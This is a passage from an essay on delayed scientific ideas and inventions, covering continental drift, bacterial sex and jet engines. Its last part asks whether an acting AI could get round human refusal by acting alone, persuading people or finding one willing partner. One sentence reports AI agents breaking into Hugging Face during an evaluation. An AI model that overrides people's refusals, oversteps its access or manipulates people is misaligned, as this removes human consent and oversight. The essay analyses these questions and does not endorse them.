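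Late recognition often came from another field. Among the thousand papers with the highest scores, about 80 per cent received at least three-quarters of their citations from outside their own discipline. In 1977 the anthropologist Wayne Zachary described the friendships in a karate club that later split in two. Hardly anyone cited the paper for about thirty years, until researchers who study networks began using the club to test their methods. The people who would find his data most useful were in a field that barely existed in 1977, so the delay was not a case of anthropologists refusing to listen.

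Inventors are another audience. In *Sleeping Beauties Cited in Patents* (2017), van Raan found that patents cited some of these long-neglected papers before other scientists took them up, and cited others only afterwards. A paper can therefore be useful to industry while scientists still rarely cite it. How rarely scientists cited a paper during its period of neglect did not predict its later scientific or technological impact.

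### Papers that were not neglected, and one that was waiting

A paper can be widely used even when it is rarely cited. The paper with the highest score of all is Herbert Freundlich's 1906 study of how dissolved substances stick to solid surfaces, whose citations began to rise sharply in 2002. Chemists had used Freundlich's equation for most of the century, but it was in their textbooks, so they had little reason to cite the original. Eugene Garfield's 1955 proposal for an index of scientific citations went unrecognized for almost fifty years by this measure, although he had been selling such an index since the 1960s.

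Recognition did come late for other papers, but the delay alone does not show why. In 1935 Albert Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen pointed out that, according to quantum mechanics, two particles that have interacted can remain linked, so that measuring one immediately tells you what you will find on measuring the other, however far away it is. They argued that the particles must have had definite properties all along, and that quantum mechanics was incomplete because it left these out. Ke and colleagues rank the paper fourteenth in all of science for delayed recognition, with a score of 2,258, and date its awakening to 1994.

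This probably happened because nobody knew how to test the argument. Obscurity cannot explain it, because Einstein was the most famous scientist in the world. In 1964 the physicist John Bell proved that if particles carry definite properties and cannot influence each other at a distance, the correlation between measurements on two particles cannot exceed a certain limit. Quantum mechanics predicts that it sometimes will. Stuart Freedman and John Clauser measured pairs of light particles in 1972 and found that it did, and Alain Aspect's group in France confirmed this with better experiments in the early 1980s. Einstein and his colleagues had therefore drawn the wrong conclusion from a real effect, now called entanglement. In the 1990s physicists began to use entanglement for secure communication and to design quantum computers, and citations of the 1935 paper rose sharply.

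For the paper's first 29 years, no theorem connected it with anything measurable, and for the next eight, no experiment had tested the theorem. After that, the audience may have been part of the problem. Many physicists regarded the foundations of quantum mechanics as philosophy, and Clauser had trouble finding a permanent academic post after testing them. In the citation record, all three periods look like a single long period of neglect.

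## How to tell which of the four was missing

A citation record shows how long an idea waited, but not why. To find the cause, it helps to check what arrived just before the idea took hold, at what point earlier well-funded attempts failed, and whether the idea did better in places where one of the four conditions was different.

A recent development is easy to spot and can be mistaken for what an idea was missing. Powered flight became feasible only with the light engines of the 1880s, but by 1903 the engine was no longer the obstacle. Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, had $50,000 from the US War Department and an engine of about 52 horsepower, more than four times as powerful as the Wright brothers'. His aircraft still fell into the Potomac River twice in late 1903, the second time nine days before the Wrights flew. The launching gear or a weak frame probably caused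 the crashes, but Langley had also done little to work out how a pilot would control the machine, which the Wrights had been practising on gliders since 1900.

Langley's failure is informative because, unlike Babbage with the Analytical Engine, he made a serious attempt.

Comparing places can help isolate the missing condition, though they usually differ in more than one. Frank Whittle, a Royal Air Force officer, applied for a patent on a jet engine in 1930. The Air Ministry was not interested, and in 1935 he let the patent lapse because he could not spare the £5 fee. In Germany, Hans von Ohain started later but had the support of the aircraft manufacturer Ernst Heinkel. A jet with von Ohain's engine flew in August 1939, and one with Whittle's flew in May 1941. Since engineers in the two countries had similar skills and materials, having an early backer probably saved a couple of years. But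 Heinkel also had a factory that could build the aircraft, so audience alone does not explain the gap.

### Which obstacle set the date?

Suppose that an idea needs evidence, tools, a receptive audience and production capacity, and that these arrive independently, $t_E$, $t_T$, $t_A$ and $t_P$ years after someone states the idea. It takes effect when the last one arrives:

$$T = \max(t_E, t_T, t_A, t_P)$$

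If evidence arrives in year 10, tools in year 15, the audience in year 25 and production capacity in year 40, the idea takes effect in year 40. A receptive audience from the start would not change that date, because nobody could make the thing until then. A biographer could truthfully describe unfair rejection from year 15 to year 25, even though it did not delay the effect.

Solving the production problem at the start would save only 15 of the 40 years, because the idea would still have to wait until year 25 for an audience. Removing the last obstacle sooner can save at most the time between its removal and the removal of the obstacle before it.

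The answer changes if the conditions depend on one another. Investors often won't pay for a factory until they believe in the product. Suppose that work on production can start only when the other three conditions are in place, and that it then takes 15 years:

$$T = \max(t_E, t_T, t_A) + 15$$

With the same dates, work starts in year 25 and the effect still comes in year 40. But if the audience is receptive from the start, work can begin when the tools arrive in year 15 and finish in year 30.

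| Change | Effect if the conditions are independent | Effect if production has to wait for the other three |
|---|---|---|
| None | Year 40 | Year 40 |
| Audience receptive from the start | Year 40 | Year 30 |
| No production problem | Year 25 | Year 25 |
| Both changes | Year 15 | Year 15 |

Both columns begin with the same date, so a historian cannot tell from the dates alone whether persuading the audience earlier would have helped. That depends on whether the people who later solved the production problem had been waiting for approval or money. If they had been working on it all along, earlier approval would have made little difference.

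A backer could also start in year 0, before the evidence was available, and finish in year 15. But a backer who did this regularly would pay for many factories to make things that turned out not to work. Limited production can also delay the evidence, as when a shortage of penicillin held up the trials that would have justified making more of it.

### Crawford's two burdens of proof

The computer meets Crawford's standard for showing that an invention had to wait for a particular technology, yet the ENIAC came 38 years after the vacuum-tube amplifier of 1907. In the essay on evidence at The Roots of Progress, Crawford considers whether computers also had to wait for more reliable tubes. The ENIAC's engineers worried about reliability, but some engineers said later that the problem was smaller than they had feared, especially if they left the tubes on. Crawford also knows of no earlier attempt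 at a fully electronic computer that failed because its tubes burned out. Crawford concludes that after 1907 the only thing missing may have been a key insight.

Anyone who claims that an invention could have come much earlier has to show that no part, material or manufacturing process was the obstacle. Crawford learned this from the draisine, a forerunner of the bicycle that riders pushed along with their feet. Crawford had described it as wood with iron tyres, both ancient technologies, but Nick Szabo pointed out that it reportedly had brass ball bearings, which were much newer and may have been essential for reducing friction.

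Crawford expects some delay even when every part is available. A commercial product normally takes a decade or more to follow a key technology, and two or three decades to follow a scientific discovery. Crawford finds a long gap more puzzling when the invention had obvious value to a major industry. By that standard, the late arrival of the cotton gin needs more explanation than that of the wheeled suitcase.

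### Bacterial sex, a postmature discovery

Zuckerman and Lederberg call a scientific discovery postmature if scientists could have made it earlier with the methods they had, could have understood it, and could have appreciated what it implied. Their example is Lederberg's own discovery, with Edward Tatum, that bacteria can combine hereditary traits from two parents.

Lederberg and Tatum mixed strains of *E. coli* that had each lost the ability to make different nutrients, then put them where only a bacterium with both sets of abilities could grow. Some colonies grew. Lederberg arrived at Tatum's laboratory in March 1946 and had the result by early May.

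Zuckerman and Lederberg argue that the experiment was feasible in principle by 1908. That year, C. H. Browning used drug resistance in much the same way, to pick out any organism that combined two traits. But he worked on a different organism and found none, and bacteriologists could not easily have translated the terminology to their own field.

Few people had a reason to try it on bacteria. In 1875 Ferdinand Cohn had named them "fission fungi", which reinforced the belief that bacteria reproduce only by splitting in two. Most bacteriologists worked on disease, while geneticists preferred larger organisms whose offspring they could see. Martinus Beijerinck in Delft was the most likely person to connect the two fields, since he knew about plant hybrids and had developed some of the necessary methods, but he too believed that bacteria only split.

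There is a stronger case that the discovery was late than that it was 38 years late. With the methods of 1946, only about 5 per cent of *E. coli* strains show recombination. A researcher choosing strains at random would have needed 14 of them for a better than even chance of finding one that worked, and failures with the first few would have seemed to confirm that bacteria do not have sex. Tatum's laboratory happened to have a suitable strain.

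Zuckerman and Lederberg are also more confident about what geneticists would have appreciated in the 1930s than in 1908. They say only that Beijerinck's school "might have" seen the significance at the earlier date, so a delay of ten or fifteen years is easier to defend than one going back to 1908. Lederberg was judging how late his own discovery came, although he and Zuckerman checked his memories against documents from the time.

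The wait from the 1930s to 1946 falls outside the four types, because nobody both thought the question worth asking and could risk failing. Lederberg was a medical student who did not need a publishable thesis, and Tatum had other projects to fall back on. Sometimes a scientist is just busy. Linus Pauling said he could have discovered the alpha helix, a common structure in proteins, eleven years earlier, "after a few hours of work".

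### Continental drift

In 1912 the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once formed a single landmass and since moved apart. The coasts of Brazil and Africa fit together, and some rock formations match across the South Atlantic. The same fossil species turn up on continents thousands of miles apart, and glaciers once covered parts of India and Africa that are now hot. Most geologists rejected the theory until the 1960s, when it became part of plate tectonics, the theory that the earth's outer layer consists of large moving plates that carry the continents.

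Historians disagree about what caused the delay. Pellegrini (2019) reviews explanations based on inadequate techniques, the lack of a mechanism, American chauvinism, and American geologists' standards for good research.

The traditional explanation is that Wegener could not say what moved the continents, which USGS's *Historical perspective* calls a "fatal weakness". Wegener thought they ploughed through the ocean floor, and the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys objected, correctly, that solid rock could not do this without breaking up. But by the end of the 1920s the British geologist Arthur Holmes had proposed a better mechanism, in which heat from radioactive elements made the rock beneath the crust circulate very slowly, rising under the mid-ocean ridges, sinking at the ocean deeps, and dragging the continents along. According to Oreskes's *Continental Drift*, many geologists thought Holmes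 had found the cause, but opposition in the United States was as strong as ever.

If continental drift had lacked only a mechanism, the one Holmes proposed should have made more difference. Geologists also accepted plate tectonics before they agreed on what drives the plates, which the USGS still describes as one of the most important unanswered questions. But a plausible mechanism helped in the 1960s, and Holmes's may not have been as well known as Oreskes suggests. In *The Zebra Pattern*, the Canadian geophysicist Lawrence Morley recalls that when he read a similar proposal more than thirty years later, he had not heard of Holmes's.

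Oreskes thinks the real obstacle was a conflict with what American geologists already believed. They thought a good scientist should weigh several hypotheses against the evidence, but Wegener seemed to have started with a theory and looked for support. They had also had great success with a model in which mountains stand high because they consist of lighter rock. Moving continents would squeeze the crust and thicken it in places, which did not fit that model. They also used the present as a guide to the past, and drift implied that it might be a poor one. In 1933 two geologists explained the shared fossils differently, proposing that narrow strips of land had once joined the continents and then sunk. Many geologists accepted these land bridges, although nobody had any other evidence for them.

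Fano and Macchia, in *Robustness and The Rejection of Wegener’s Continental Drift in the Thirties*, try to calculate how convincing drift should have been at the time. They begin with a probability of only 5 per cent because the theory was so speculative, then estimate how likely each kind of evidence would be if drift were true and if it were false.

| Evidence in the 1930s | Probability if drift is true | Probability if drift is false | Ratio |
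|---|---|---|---|
| Signs of ancient climates | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 |
| Shared fossils | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 |
| Matching rocks | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 |
| Fit of the coastlines | 0.9 | 0.4 | 2.25 |
| No direct evidence of movement | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.11 |
| Success of the Americans' model of mountains | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.44 |

The ratios multiply to 81. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, turns odds of 5 to 95 into 405 to 95, a probability of 81 per cent. Fano and Macchia conclude that rejecting drift was irrational and that geologists should at least have pursued it.

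The inputs are their own judgements, and the result depends on those inputs more than they suggest. If land bridges explained the fossils as well as drift did, the ratio for fossils would be 1 instead of 9, and the final probability would be 32 per cent. Counting fossils and ancient climates as a single kind of evidence would also give 32 per cent, and this is partly justified because geologists often inferred the climate from the fossils. Even so, a one-in-three chance that the continents move would have been an excellent reason to investigate.

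Continental drift won more support outside North America. According to Works in Progress' *On the origin of continents* (2026), some European scientists kept working on it, and it won over a larger share of scientists in Europe's colonies and former colonies. This comparison doesn't cleanly separate audience from evidence, because the audiences had the same published evidence but differed partly in what else they had seen. Geologists of the time relied on rocks that they or people they trusted had examined, and the historian Henry Frankel attributes the split to differences in local geology. Alexander du Toit, Wegener's most important supporter, travelled from South Africa to South America to compare the rocks, and American geologists who went to Antarctica often came to support drift as well.

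Du Toit and Holmes, who supported continental drift, were free to pursue it for decades, but neither found proof that others had to accept. A friendlier American audience would have meant more believers in the 1930s, but it probably wouldn't have led to plate tectonics.

### The magnetic stripes

The decisive evidence came from the sea floor, and collecting it required new instruments. In 1946 Morley was surveying the earth's magnetic field on foot, at a mile a day. A magnetometer towed behind an aircraft, which researchers had tested during the war for detecting submarines, could cover a mile in about 20 seconds. About ten years later, Ronald Mason and Arthur Raff towed a magnetometer behind a ship off the west coast of North America. Their map, published in 1961, showed long parallel stripes of stronger and weaker magnetism, which they could not explain.

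Harry Hess and Robert Dietz had suggested that new sea floor forms from molten rock at the mid-ocean ridges and spreads outwards. Lava records the direction of the earth's magnetic field as it cools, and some geophysicists believed the field had reversed many times. Morley realised that a spreading sea floor would then record each reversal as a stripe. A pair of stripes was about 35 kilometres wide, and he estimated that two reversals took about a million years, so the floor moved roughly 3.5 centimetres a year. Astronomers later measured the continents moving at 1.5 to 5 centimetres a year.

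Morley sent this idea to *Nature* in February 1963, and the journal replied that it had no room. He then tried the *Journal of Geophysical Research*, where a reviewer called the idea interesting but more suitable for discussion "over martinis". On 7 September *Nature* published essentially the same idea from Frederick Vine and Drummond Matthews. The rejections deprived Morley of the credit but delayed the idea's publication by at most seven months.

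Vine later told Morley that his own paper had also been poorly received at first. Maurice Ewing's group at what is now the Lamont-Doherty Earth Observatory in New York argued that the magnetic data were unreliable and did not match the prediction. Then Walter Pitman, also at the observatory, obtained a magnetic profile in which the stripes on one side of a ridge mirrored those on the other (Lamont-Doherty Earth Observatory, *Walter Pitman and the Smoking Gun of Plate Tectonics*). Ewing's group changed its mind in 1966 and 1967, and most earth scientists did the same within a few years, though a few prominent Americans held out well into the 1970s (Times Higher Education, *The shifting fortunes of drift*).

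If mere prejudice had kept geologists from accepting continental drift, they would not have changed their minds so quickly when better data arrived. Oreskes can reply that American geologists had by then already relaxed the commitments that made drift unacceptable to them. The speed of the change does not rule this out.

The decade before 1966 is harder to judge. The magnetism of ancient rocks on land also indicated that continents had moved, and the geophysicist John Milsom thinks this should have established drift by 1956, when Keith Runcorn compared results from Europe and North America. Runcorn's paper appeared in an obscure Canadian journal and attracted little attention. But the method had a poor reputation for good reason. Morley once found that banging his samples on a table could turn their magnetism by as much as 90 degrees. By 1955 researchers could remove this unstable magnetism,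 yet the results for older rocks remained confusing.

In a 2025 lecture at the Royal Institution in London, Oreskes offered another explanation. According to the Institute of Historical Research's *Rethinking the origins of plate tectonics* (2025), she argued that the main pieces of the theory were in place in the 1930s and that military secrecy then delayed it for three decades. Secret data do not fit any of the four types neatly, because the evidence exists but most scientists cannot see it. Milsom replied that the key data did not exist in the 1930s, even in secret, because no instrument before the Second World War could have found the magnetic stripes. He also pointed out that seismologists lacked a good worldwide network until the 1960s, when governments set one up largely to detect nuclear tests.

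Milsom is right about the stripes, so secrecy cannot explain most of the thirty years. But the magnetometer existed for about a decade before Mason and Raff used it at sea, and lack of interest may have prolonged that wait. When they had the chance to put one on a government survey ship, no institution would pay for it. Roger Revelle, the director of the Scripps Institution of Oceanography, paid for it from his own research budget. If the profession had taken continental drift seriously, it might have sent a magnetometer to sea several years earlier. Missing tools therefore explain the delay in plate tectonics up to the 1940s, and an unreceptive audience may explain up to ten years after that.

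### Potter's survey of 190 inventions

Case studies like these cannot show how often each obstacle is the last to be removed, because historians write about the most interesting delays. For a broader view, Brian Potter asked Claude in May 2026 how much earlier each of 190 major inventions could have been built. Claude gave dates for 166 of them. It judged that most could not have come much earlier, and that the limit was more often technology than science. Marginal Revolution notes that Potter published the full prompt and the output for each invention, so readers can check individual answers.

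The jet engine shows how technology can be the limit when the science is known. John Barber patented a gas turbine in England in 1791, but a gas turbine has to drive its own compressor, so a modest improvement in the efficiency of both parts can determine whether the engine works. Suppose that a perfect turbine would produce 100 units of power and a perfect compressor would use 60. If both are 70 per cent efficient, the turbine produces 70 units, the compressor needs about 86, and the engine cannot run. If both are 85 per cent efficient, the turbine produces 85 units and the compressor needs about 71, which leaves 14 to push the aircraft. Engineers also needed metals that stayed strong at high temperatures.

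Humphry Davy suggested in 1800 that nitrous oxide might be useful in surgery, but surgeons did not take up general anaesthesia until a dentist demonstrated ether in Boston in October 1846. Surgeons in London were using it before the end of the year. Because they accepted it so quickly, what had been missing was probably evidence from a convincing trial, which somebody could have carried out decades earlier.

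Potter's question left out whether an invention would have been useful and whether anyone would have wanted it. René Laennec's first stethoscope, in 1816, was a rolled-up sheet of paper, so someone could have built one long before. But it might not have been much use, because a doctor in 1700 who heard a crackle in a patient's chest would not have known what it meant. Laennec worked that out by comparing the sounds with the damage he found at autopsies, in a period when French doctors had begun to study disease in this way.

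The list also includes only inventions that eventually succeeded, and each gap starts when the invention became possible, even if no one had thought of it yet. Potter's figures therefore don't measure how long a stated idea stalled. They also depend on Claude having noticed every necessary part, and Crawford's mistake about the draisine shows that a careful person can easily miss one.

Hindsight makes such judgements harder. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Those who were told how it ended thought that outcome had been more predictable than the others did. Knowing that an invention works has a similar effect, because it lets people ignore the other designs an inventor would have had to consider. Claude, like historians, has read about what worked. Zuckerman and Lederberg acknowledged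 the problem when they wrote that scientists' neglect of a premature discovery can be observed historically, while the lateness of a postmature one is "retrospective conjecture".

If Potter's main result is roughly right, unreceptive audiences seldom delayed the first working version of a major invention for long. They may still have delayed its spread, as factory owners did with electric motors, but the survey did not measure that.

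## Whether an AI that acts could do without a receptive audience

If Potter's survey is right, an AI that needed nobody's approval would not have brought many major inventions forward, though it might have helped to spread them. The argument that such a system could do without a receptive audience has six steps:

1. Some correct ideas stalled only because other people would not accept them.
2. An acting system, meaning an AI that can use software, money, machines or hired people, can carry out its own ideas.
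3. So an idea that lacks only acceptance need not stall for an acting system.
4. Other correct ideas stalled because the physical capacity to make the thing did not exist.
5. An acting system cannot use capacity that does not exist.
6. So an idea that lacks physical capacity would stall for an acting system too.

The weak step is from 2 to 3. The system can get round a refusal only if it can carry out the idea without the people who refused, and that depends on what it needed from them. A system with its own budget does not need an investor, and it can act on a forecast that nobody else believes. But it cannot lawfully issue itself a licence, or take a medicine on a patient's behalf. Even when the system can get round a refusal, the idea advances only as far as the next obstacle.

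An AI that acts can get around a refusal in three ways. It can act alone, change people's minds, or find one willing partner in cases where an inventor would once have needed a whole profession to agree.

### Amodei's limits on intelligence

In October 2024 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay on what would limit a system much more intelligent than people. Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024) quotes the essay's comparison with an air force, which gains little from more pilots once it has run out of planes. Amodei proposed asking how much being smarter helps with any given task, and how soon. The essay names five limits. *Marginal Returns to Intelligence*, an online simulator based on the essay, applies them to fields such as drug discovery.

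| Amodei's limit, with an example | Nearest of the four obstacles | Ways round it, in Amodei's view |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world: cells and animals grow at their own pace | Missing evidence, or missing production capacity if the delay is in building something | Some, such as experiments in a dish that replace experiments on live animals |
| Need for data: particle physicists have more theories than data to choose between them | Missing evidence or missing tools | Some, such as designing a bigger particle accelerator |
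| Complexity: chaotic systems are hard to predict | None | Few |
| Constraints from humans: laws, habits and governments | Unreceptive audience | Some, such as better clinical trials, or places with less bureaucracy |
| Physical laws: nothing travels faster than light | None, because the thing will never be possible | None |

Amodei expects these limits to hold intelligence back a great deal at first and less later, as intelligent systems find ways around most of them. This broadly agrees with the six-step argument, but Amodei adds that a system that shares human values would not want to break laws or hurt people to get its way. Such a system would therefore accept some refusals that it could ignore.

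The economist Tyler Cowen, who writes at Marginal Revolution, agrees with much of Amodei's essay but thinks human failings, institutions and laws will slow progress more than Amodei does. This is hard to judge even for one of Amodei's own examples, supersonic flight, which he lists among the technologies held back by regulation or misplaced fear. The United States did ban civilian supersonic flight over land in 1973, but Rosenberg pointed out that Concorde also cost far more than it was worth.

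### Acting alone

Software is where an AI could most easily act alone, because a program takes effect as soon as a computer runs it. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that by October 2026 AI was writing most of Google DeepMind's production code. But about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, so AI worked by itself on at most 12 per cent. Google also wanted the code and had decided in advance to let AI write it. AI-written code is therefore evidence of how much a system can do for a receptive owner, but little evidence of what it could do if the owner refused.

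Trying out an unpopular idea needs less permission than putting one into use. In early October 2026 OpenAI released solutions or partial solutions to 372 of about 4,000 open mathematics problems it had given to a model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the cost of each result very roughly at $100 to $1,000. At that cost, nobody has to persuade a grant committee that a problem is worth an attempt, whereas researchers studying the ulcer bacterium had to borrow from other projects to test an idea that funders did not value.

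This may already have made a difference. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* covers a model's answer to a well-known conjecture. The mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood thinks people had made little progress on it probably because they believed it was true. Another mathematician, Andrew Sutherland, told the magazine that a reputation for difficulty can keep a problem unsolved by putting people off. In both cases people had not looked hard enough for an answer, rather than rejecting one that somebody had already found.

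Acting alone in the physical world is harder. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has written that AI models increasingly help to command robots in warehouses, factories and laboratories. But the owners of those buildings can refuse to let an AI operate there.

A refusal does not always stop an AI system. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. But ignoring people in this way is of little use when an idea needs their continued cooperation.

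### Persuading people

Large experiments suggest that AI can change people's minds at least as well as other people can. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes one in which 1,242 people in the United States took a quiz of trivia and forecasting questions. Some took it alone, and others exchanged messages with a persuader without knowing whether it was a person or an AI. The experimenters paid bonuses to the most accurate quiz takers and the most effective persuaders.

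*Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger et al., 2025) reports that quiz takers chose the answer an AI argued for in 67.5 per cent of cases, compared with 59.9 per cent for a human persuader. The AI, a version of Claude that is now more than two years old, raised accuracy by about 12 percentage points when it argued for correct answers and lowered it by about 15 when it argued for wrong ones.

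Hackenburg and colleagues ran a much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), in which 76,977 people in Britain discussed 707 political issues with 19 models. The most persuasive set-up moved opinions by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, and by about 26 points among people who initially disagreed. In the conversations the researchers followed up, roughly 40 per cent of the effect remained a month later.

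Knowing that the author is an AI may not make much difference either. Gallegos and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans AI-written policy arguments, which moved their opinions by an average of 9.7 points. The effect was about the same whether the researchers labeled the author as an AI, as a human expert or not at all. Authorship mattered much more to the committee that rejected Lord Rayleigh's paper when it lacked his name.

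These effects are large for a short conversation or a single message, but nobody in the experiments had much to lose by changing their mind. The American geologists who rejected continental drift would have had to give up a successful model of mountains. Someone who has never thought much about a policy is probably easier to persuade.

Hackenburg and colleagues found that the training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. If an AI can argue almost as well for a false idea as for a true one, its success in convincing someone is weak evidence that the idea is true. People who know this have good reason to distrust the AI and resist its arguments, even when it is right.

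### A proof that experts could check

Some evidence can be accepted without trusting whoever supplies it. Lean, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof written in a formal language, applies the same rules whoever wrote the proof. In October 2026 it helped persuade computer scientists to abandon a hypothesis that had guided their work for almost thirty years.

The hypothesis concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT, which has $n$ switches and a list of rules. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and at least one of the three has to be in its named position. The puzzle is to find out whether any setting of the switches obeys every rule. Ten switches have about 1,000 possible settings, and each extra switch doubles that number, so nobody could try every setting of a few hundred switches.

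In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that there is some fixed number $c > 0$ such that every method for 3-SAT needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps in the worst case. Researchers used it to argue that many other problems were hard too. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI released an AI's proof that the hypothesis is false. It describes a method whose number of steps, leaving out smaller factors, is

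$$2^{O(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n})}$$

Dividing the exponent by $n$ leaves a constant times $\log\log n / \sqrt{\log n}$. This shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows, so it eventually falls below any chosen $c$.

Experts accepted the result quickly. Cook's *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (2026) reports that Shiva Kintali posted a simplified proof on the day of the release. Anthropic published its own refutation, and the computer scientist Ryan O'Donnell wrote another simplified account. On 28 October Lance Fortnow, who studies how hard computational problems are, wrote in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that he had not verified the proof but that it was safe to assume the hypothesis was "toast".

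Fortnow had at least three reasons to believe a proof he had not checked. The proof had passed a check in Lean, two companies had reached the same conclusion, and colleagues had understood it well enough to simplify it. It is hard to say how much the Lean check contributed to his belief. But according to Quanta Magazine, Lean also gave mathematicians confidence in OpenAI's September result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow.

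In addition to using Lean, OpenAI asked Ryan Williams of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to lead the effort to understand and release the proof. He recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi, whose hypothesis the proof refuted. OpenAI did not pay them or ask them to sign a confidentiality agreement, according to 许 (2026), in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*. Impagliazzo found the first version completely unreadable, so the team prepared a clearer one before the release. The reviewers explained their part to their colleagues in *Message to the TCS Community on ETH*.

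People also have to check that Lean has verified the right statement. Of the results OpenAI released earlier in October, 42 per cent came with a complete Lean proof. But four days later, Leech and colleagues noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal versions of the problems matched the originals.

Readers may understand little of a proof even after it has been checked. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls checking every step of a difficult proof as a student in 1985. When his supervisor asked for the intuition behind it, he had none. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI called its October manuscripts "raw research data" and asked outside experts to organise groups to make sense of them.

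The refutation has already changed what experts believe, but it has had little practical effect so far and may never have much. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of the new method will ever beat the programs engineers already use for such puzzles. A rough calculation supports him. A method from 1985 that Cook describes takes about $2^{0.69n}$ steps for $n$ switches. If the constant hidden in OpenAI's formula is 1 and the logarithms are base 2, the new method needs fewer steps only above about $5 \times 10^{25}$ switches, though the true constant may differ.

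Mathematics is also an unusually easy case, because a proof can settle the question and nobody has to change a habit or spend money to accept it. Even there, results can appear faster than people can read them. TechRadar's *Sam Altman defends OpenAI’s science blitz* reports that academics have called the rush of AI-written papers a "giant bomb". Fortnow predicted in Computational Complexity's *Our Days Are Numbered* (2025) that computer checking would let referees spend less time on whether a proof was correct and more on whether it deserved publication. If so, a correct result could still stall because nobody thought it worth reading.

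### One willing partner

Winning over a profession is often unnecessary. Ernst Heinkel's support was enough to get a jet engine into the air, and Roger Revelle's research budget was enough to get a magnetometer out to sea.

Suppose that 50 organisations could carry out an idea, and that each independently has a 5 per cent chance of agreeing to do so. The chance that at least one agrees is $1 - 0.95^{50}$, or about 92 per cent, while the chance that most of them agree is practically zero. An AI that acts could approach all 50 at once, with a different proposal for each. Real organisations decide less independently, since they consult the same experts and watch one another, so a bad reputation could lead most of them to refuse.

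A system with money could also hire people who didn't believe in the idea. Joseph Clement made thousands of parts for Babbage's Difference Engine without having to share Babbage's hopes for it, and he stopped work over a payment dispute.

The same arithmetic applies to bad ideas. If each of 50 organisations has a 5 per cent chance of overlooking a serious danger, at least one will probably go ahead. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. Polanyi defended the scientific consensus partly because it keeps out cranks, and an AI that needed only one partner would bypass that consensus whether it was right or wrong.

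One partner is usually enough for a demonstration, but not for an idea that works only when many people change what they do.

### Ideas that work through other people

In *Superintelligence Isn't Enough*, the political scientist Fukuyama recalls a talk in which an engineer from a leading AI company suggested that advanced AI could soon bring clean drinking water to struggling cities in poor countries. Fukuyama objects that people already know what a good water system looks like. But residents don't want to pay higher bills, unionised workers fear losing their jobs to automation, shopkeepers don't want the street dug up, and the finance minister has other priorities. In some cities, armed gangs buy water cheaply and resell it at extortionate prices. Fukuyama concludes that a superintelligent machine might understand these obstacles but would have no way of overcoming them.

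The claim that an acting system can carry out its own ideas faces a strong objection, because some ideas consist largely of what other people do. Even in his own ward, Semmelweis depended on the students to wash their hands. A water company cannot stay solvent unless its customers pay, however well an AI has designed the pipes.

"No way" goes too far, though. Phnom Penh was a poor city emerging from civil war, yet it raised the share of its residents with piped water from about a quarter in 1993 to about 90 per cent some fifteen years later. The water authority had a determined director, political backing and foreign money. An AI might help such a director find leaks, plan a fair tariff or work out whom to compensate, but it would be advising somebody with authority and would need that person to be receptive.

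Laws are a different kind of obstacle because they can stop an idea that everyone directly involved wants. A patient may trust an AI's prescription, but a pharmacist still needs legal authority to fill it. On 5 October 2026, Utah began a pilot that lets Nolla Health's AI write new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). Nolla Health says this is a first for the United States. Utah had already let another company's AI renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines.

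Nolla's AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, and the state loosens its supervision in stages. A physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, the physician reviews decisions after they are made, and from then on checks a weekly sample.

Utah is a good example of a single willing partner, since the company did not have to persuade the other 49 states. But the state kept the power to decide how much the AI could do, and used that power to collect evidence. If the AI made a serious mistake in one prescription out of every 200, there would be a 61 per cent chance of seeing no such mistakes among the first 100 patients, but only an 8 per cent chance among the first 500. A more intelligent system might make fewer mistakes, but the state would still need to watch it treat several hundred people to be confident of that.

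## Whether better reasoning could make up for missing evidence

Utah's regulators have to wait for evidence about how well an AI prescribes. An AI that tries to make discoveries may also have to wait for evidence, unless it can learn more from existing knowledge than people have.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think the wait could be short. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, their 2025 book on the dangers of AI, they grant that minds a thousand times faster than ours would not produce technology a thousand times faster. They compare this to a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours on horseback. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the travel to 12 minutes, but the hour in the shop remains, so the trip is only two and a half times as fast.

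However, they think a better mind could also reduce the time spent gathering evidence. It might realise that old observations already contain the answer, find a quicker test, run many rough tests at once, or build something that works whichever theory is true. They give GPS satellites as an example of the last approach, because engineers prepared them to run with or without a correction for Einstein's theory of relativity. This spared the engineers a separate experiment, but they still had to put a clock in orbit to learn which setting was right.

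The opposing view is that several theories usually fit the available data, and only a new observation can distinguish between them. Philosophers call this underdetermination. AI's recent successes in mathematics do not settle the disagreement, because mathematics needs no new observations.

### Four explanations of Mercury's orbit

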